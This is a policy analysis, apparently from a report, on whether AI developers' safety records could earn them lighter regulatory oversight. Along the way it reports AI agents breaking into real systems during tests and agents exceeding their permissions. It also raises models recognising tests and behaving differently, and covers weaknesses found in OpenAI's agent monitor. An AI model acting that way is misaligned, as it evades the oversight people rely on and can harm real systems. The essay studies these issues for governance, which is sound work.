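A developer's safety framework is the natural place to look for its record. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by late 2025, and more than half of those frameworks dated from that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls their effectiveness uncertain. Outsiders have done little to check whether companies comply, partly because the frameworks are new, public information is scarce and there is no standard audit.

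*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. A low score does not show that a company behaves dangerously, since a young industry will do badly against the standards of older ones. Many commitments were also so vague that outsiders could hardly tell whether a company had kept them, which is a more serious problem for an entry test.

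Developers have kept their more specific promises unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. A regulator would care more about protecting weights than about watermarking. Some of the difference in performance may reflect secrecy, because companies have good reason not to describe their security in public.

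Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They gave Anthropic a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, and they failed three others. They also found that the top four had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did.

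Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which received a failing grade, told Axios that the method penalizes companies that release their weights openly. The grades are therefore informed opinions rather than measurements. The institute also acknowledges that it could not verify companies' claims and had trouble distinguishing poor safety practice from poor disclosure.

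#### Four disputed cases

Brittney Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes specific cases that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has documented:

- **xAI.** Its framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week after publishing this rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. It argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.
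- **OpenAI.** In February 2026 it released a model that it had rated "High" for hacking ability. Under its framework, that rating appeared to require safeguards against the model acting on its own against people's wishes. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.
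- **Google.** The same month, it released an update that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the earlier model. Its framework called for new evaluations after a material improvement. Google first said that the earlier model's evaluations covered the update, then that it had done more.
- **Anthropic.** Also in February, it removed the central commitment of its framework, to pause development if it could not meet its own safety requirements.

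The xAI case is the clearest breach because the rule contained a number. The OpenAI and Google cases depend on how one interprets the rules, and no independent body existed to settle the question before release. Anthropic changed its rule openly, so an auditor checking whether it followed its current framework would find nothing wrong.

Companies can have good reasons for revising a framework. They wrote the early versions before they knew much about these models, and a rule that made sense in 2023 may be useless or harmful now. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, said the old one had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had given in to it. By this reasoning, dropping the pledge could make the company's risk assessments more honest.

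That defense is reasonable, but it creates a problem for a trusted-developer regime. If a developer would lose its lighter oversight by crossing a danger threshold, the regime would recreate the pressure Karnofsky describes. Officials would also need to approve any change to a trusted developer's framework, because otherwise the developer could keep its status by lowering the standard.

### What outside access revealed at Anthropic

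Anthropic's framework includes an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors could advance faster than anyone can check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but estimated that the pace had less than doubled.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was allowed to read the private version too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

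METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on the progress it expected rather than the progress it had observed.

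In Anthropic's defense, its public statement matched its central estimate, and it gave METR the document that made the criticism possible. The episode shows how much a summary can leave out when a company has a reason to be on one side of a threshold, but it is not evidence of a cover-up. Auditors in Gujarat likewise reported many readings just below the legal limit, but those readings were false, unlike Anthropic's estimate.

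#### How much access it took

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the larger project that included the review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. They conducted about fifteen staff interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. They accepted no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

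Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly defined tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. With uncertainty this wide, an honest company and an expert evaluator could disagree about whether the pace had doubled. A regulator that tied lighter oversight to such a threshold would need to decide in advance whether unclear evidence counts for or against the developer.

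The access also had limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR noted that it might lose access in the future if it criticized redactions, a worry that a regulator with legal powers would not have.

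METR's other reviews show how much the terms can vary. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a one-month pilot in which Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic, so this kind of access is not unique to one company.

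METR's work also gives a rough idea of how much work it would take to check a developer's record properly. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is a little over half a year of one person's time, and that covered one question at one company. Examining four such questions a year at each of five developers would take about eleven full-time experts. A government could afford that, though it might struggle to hire them. But a regulator that did all this before trusting a developer, and repeated it often enough to notice changes, would already be overseeing the developer quite closely.

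### What disclosed incidents prove

After the July incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real systems during tests, both companies disclosed more cases. Anthropic counted four of its own in its September assessment. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving.

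The number of published cases depends on how many incidents happen, how many the company notices, and how many it chooses to publish. It therefore doesn't show that OpenAI is almost five times as dangerous as Anthropic, or that a developer with no published cases is safer than either. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents a year, notices eight and publishes them all. Another has 30, notices six and publishes two. The second has three times as many incidents but appears to have a quarter as many.

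A company can go a long time without noticing that its safeguards have failed, as the largest gap Anthropic disclosed this year shows. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarizes the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors chatted with the models and rated them. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so the usual reviews did not cover these exchanges.

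Anthropic then used one of its models to search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from contractors hired to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. But its first risk report, published in February while the filters were still off, had rated one risk "very low", and the company has since changed that rating to "low". A regulator that had granted Anthropic trusted status in February would have relied on a report that was wrong, even though the company sincerely believed it.

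The disclosure shows that Anthropic eventually found the problem and was willing to publish it, both good signs about a company. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been skeptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it did not have to. The disclosure does not rule out other problems, and Anthropic itself said the discovery made other unknown problems of the same kind more likely. Anthropic also published selectively. A Claude model that it asked to check the draft criticized the company for redacting an entire incident, which the model described as among the most informative.

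#### Punishing and rewarding disclosure

A regime that removed a developer's status after every disclosed incident would encourage developers to disclose less or to stop looking for problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar point about laws that apply only to models with known dangerous properties, since such laws would give developers a reason not to investigate. But a regime that rewarded disclosure with lighter oversight might favor companies that enjoy recognition, as Performance Track did, and a company could disclose small problems to earn credit.

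An AI regulator could avoid both problems by separating the penalty for an incident from the amount of oversight, as EPA's Audit Policy did. It could reduce fines for developers that report their own incidents, and penalize concealment heavily enough that hiding an incident is riskier than reporting it. The regulator might still inspect a developer more often for a while after an incident, but it would do so to find the cause, regardless of who reported the incident.

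Outside investigation also makes disclosure more credible. METR carried out a brief independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Bot Mutiny describes a separate three-week exercise in which METR and another research group found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected the live system, but METR had not verified this.

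### Why passing tests is weak evidence

A developer could offer its test results instead of its incident record. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone misuses it, but they are much less useful for showing that a model is safe.

A test covers a small number of situations, while the public will use a popular model in millions of others, and some users will try to make it misbehave. A model may also do more in use than it did in the test, because users give it better tools, more computing time or other models to work with.

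A model may also recognize a test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use, whether or not anyone intended it to. Its test results would then be weak evidence of how it usually behaves. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The hacking incidents suggest the opposite danger too, because models that believed they were in a simulation took actions with real effects.

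Tests can also become too easy. Before the release of Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably could not automate large research projects reliably, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the problem in the title of METR's November update on research abilities, which describes "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities" as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

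The Future of Life Institute reports that outside testers finished evaluating an OpenAI model only after the company had been using it widely in-house for some time. A test timed to public release would come too late to prevent an accident during internal use.

Testing is still useful, but a developer has a much better case if it combines tests with monitoring in use, limits on what the model can access and evidence about how it trained the model than if it has test scores alone. But most of that evidence concerns a particular model, so it supports a decision about that model more than it supports trusting the developer with the next one. The FDA similarly found that appraising a company could not replace reviewing its product.

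### Twenty clean releases

Suppose a developer has released 20 frontier models and none has caused a catastrophe. If every release carries the same risk p, independently of the others, the chance of 20 clean releases is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest risk that the record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A developer whose releases each had a 14% chance of causing a catastrophe would still have about a 5% chance of a clean record after 20 releases. The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone cannot rule out a risk that high, and ruling out much smaller risks would take far more releases than any developer will make.

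| Clean releases | Highest risk per release left open (95% confidence) | Time needed at four releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 5 years |
| 100 | 3% | 25 years |
| 299 | 1% | 75 years |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 749 years |

Combining five developers' records would shorten the wait in the 1% row to 15 years, but this assumes that all five are equally safe. If they were, there would be no reason to trust some more than others.

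The record also does little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per release and a careless one has a 1% risk. Their chances of 20 clean releases are 98% and 82%. An official who initially gave a developer a 50% chance of being careful would raise that to about 55% after 20 clean releases.

A clean record is weaker evidence about new models because they can do things that earlier ones could not. Suppose each release is a fifth more likely to cause a catastrophe than the one before. Then 20 clean releases could not rule out a risk of up to about 53% for the next one. That figure is an upper limit, not a forecast. Better safeguards might also make newer models safer, but a clean record cannot show whether they outweigh the risk from new capabilities.

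The best way to judge a developer's record is to count smaller failures that could have led to a disaster, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with reactors. These happen more often than disasters, so a regulator can learn from them sooner. Over a year, a developer might have hundreds of cases in which an agent exceeded its permissions or a filter failed. If every developer had to record them in the same way, a steady fall would be evidence of improvement. It would be weaker evidence about disasters that give no warning. At present, developers also decide what to look for and what to publish.

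### Harm, competition and the lack of a peer group

Even a small error rate may be unacceptable if nobody can undo the harm. Harrington's scheme relies on demoting a firm after it breaks a rule, but demoting a developer after its model has helped someone release a dangerous virus would achieve very little. Demotion would also achieve very little after a developer had published a model's weights, because anyone who had copied them could keep using them.

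Most of what a developer does is reversible. It can usually withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, correct a misleading report or restore an earlier version. A regulator could therefore relax oversight only where it could reverse the result in time, and keep full checks on published model weights, biological capabilities and models that help build other models.

Competition can make a developer value its good standing less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended the weaker pause pledge by saying the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Harrington's scheme fails under this kind of short-term pressure, because a developer that expects the next two years to decide who leads the industry may not care much how often officials inspect it after that.

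Supporters can answer that this is why careful companies need a reward. If trusted status let a developer release its products sooner, caution would help it compete. Gallagher suggests a different remedy, arguing that Anthropic's rules failed because they applied to Anthropic alone. Binding every developer to the same minimum rules would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of caution without requiring the government to decide whom to trust. A reward might still encourage caution beyond that minimum, but one large enough to affect competition would also give every developer a strong reason to look safer than it is.

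It is also hard to define a good record when there are so few developers. OSHA can compare a factory with its industry's average, but five or ten AI developers are too few to provide a stable average. In the seven months after the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. A regime that trusted the top four would have admitted xAI in December and removed it in July. If the regime had instead required a grade of B or better, no developer would have qualified in either edition.

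A regulator with few companies to oversee can study each in depth, so it has less need to compare them with an industry average. The NRC rates reactor faults on a fixed scale of risk, regardless of how other plants perform. METR (2025) proposed a similar approach for AI, assessing the risk from each company as a whole. But a fixed scale requires numbers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that most safety frameworks lack explicit quantitative limits on risk.

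### Newcomers and established developers

A track record takes time to build, so a regime that requires one favors companies that already have one. If trusted developers could release models weeks earlier, a careful new company would face longer delays than its established rivals because it is new. Those rivals would also have more lawyers and compliance staff to prepare their applications.

Part of the answer is that most small companies would never enter the system. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a law covering only developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Any company above that line can afford compliance staff, but it would still lack a track record, and senators objected when the FDA tried to admit software companies without one.

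AI may also make compliance cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that future AI systems will be able to run safety tests, write transparency reports, track changes in the law and report incidents. This would help smaller companies most, since large ones can bear the costs more easily. The paper suggests laws that take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work.

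If that happens, it will also weaken the case for earned autonomy, because an exemption from paperwork that costs little is not worth much. The paper acknowledges that AI cannot shorten a fixed waiting period or replace a test that requires people. A frontier developer would most want to avoid these delays, which are also among the checks officials would have most reason to keep.

### Relief for paperwork and small updates

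Many of these objections are much weaker if the relief is small. A regulator could let a developer with a good reporting record file one safety report instead of several overlapping ones, send routine figures twice a year instead of every month, or fix a software fault without waiting for approval. If the regulator had misjudged the developer, it would have lost some information and could ask for it again. Twenty clean filings are also better evidence about the next filing than 20 clean releases are about the next model, because filing stays much the same task each time.

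Small updates are harder to handle, because someone has to decide which updates count as small. Google initially relied on an earlier model's evaluations for an update that more than doubled a test score. Gallagher suspects that the update was running on a new model, which Google announced a week later. If a trusted developer could classify its own updates, it could avoid review by calling a new model an improvement to an old one.

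A regulator could reduce this risk by setting its own definition of a small update. An update would qualify only if it stayed within fixed limits on a set of dangerous abilities, gave the model no new tools or permissions, and left its safeguards unchanged. Officials would run some of the tests themselves, without warning. They should also compare each update with the last version that had a full review, rather than with the previous update. Ten updates that each raise a score by 3% might look unimportant individually, but together they raise it by 34%.

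With those conditions in place, it is less clear why the developer's record should matter. An update that passes is low-risk whoever made it, and Congress has let FDA treat planned changes to medical devices this way without first deciding which companies to trust. A good record could still justify having officials repeat the developer's tests less often, as long as they never stop entirely.
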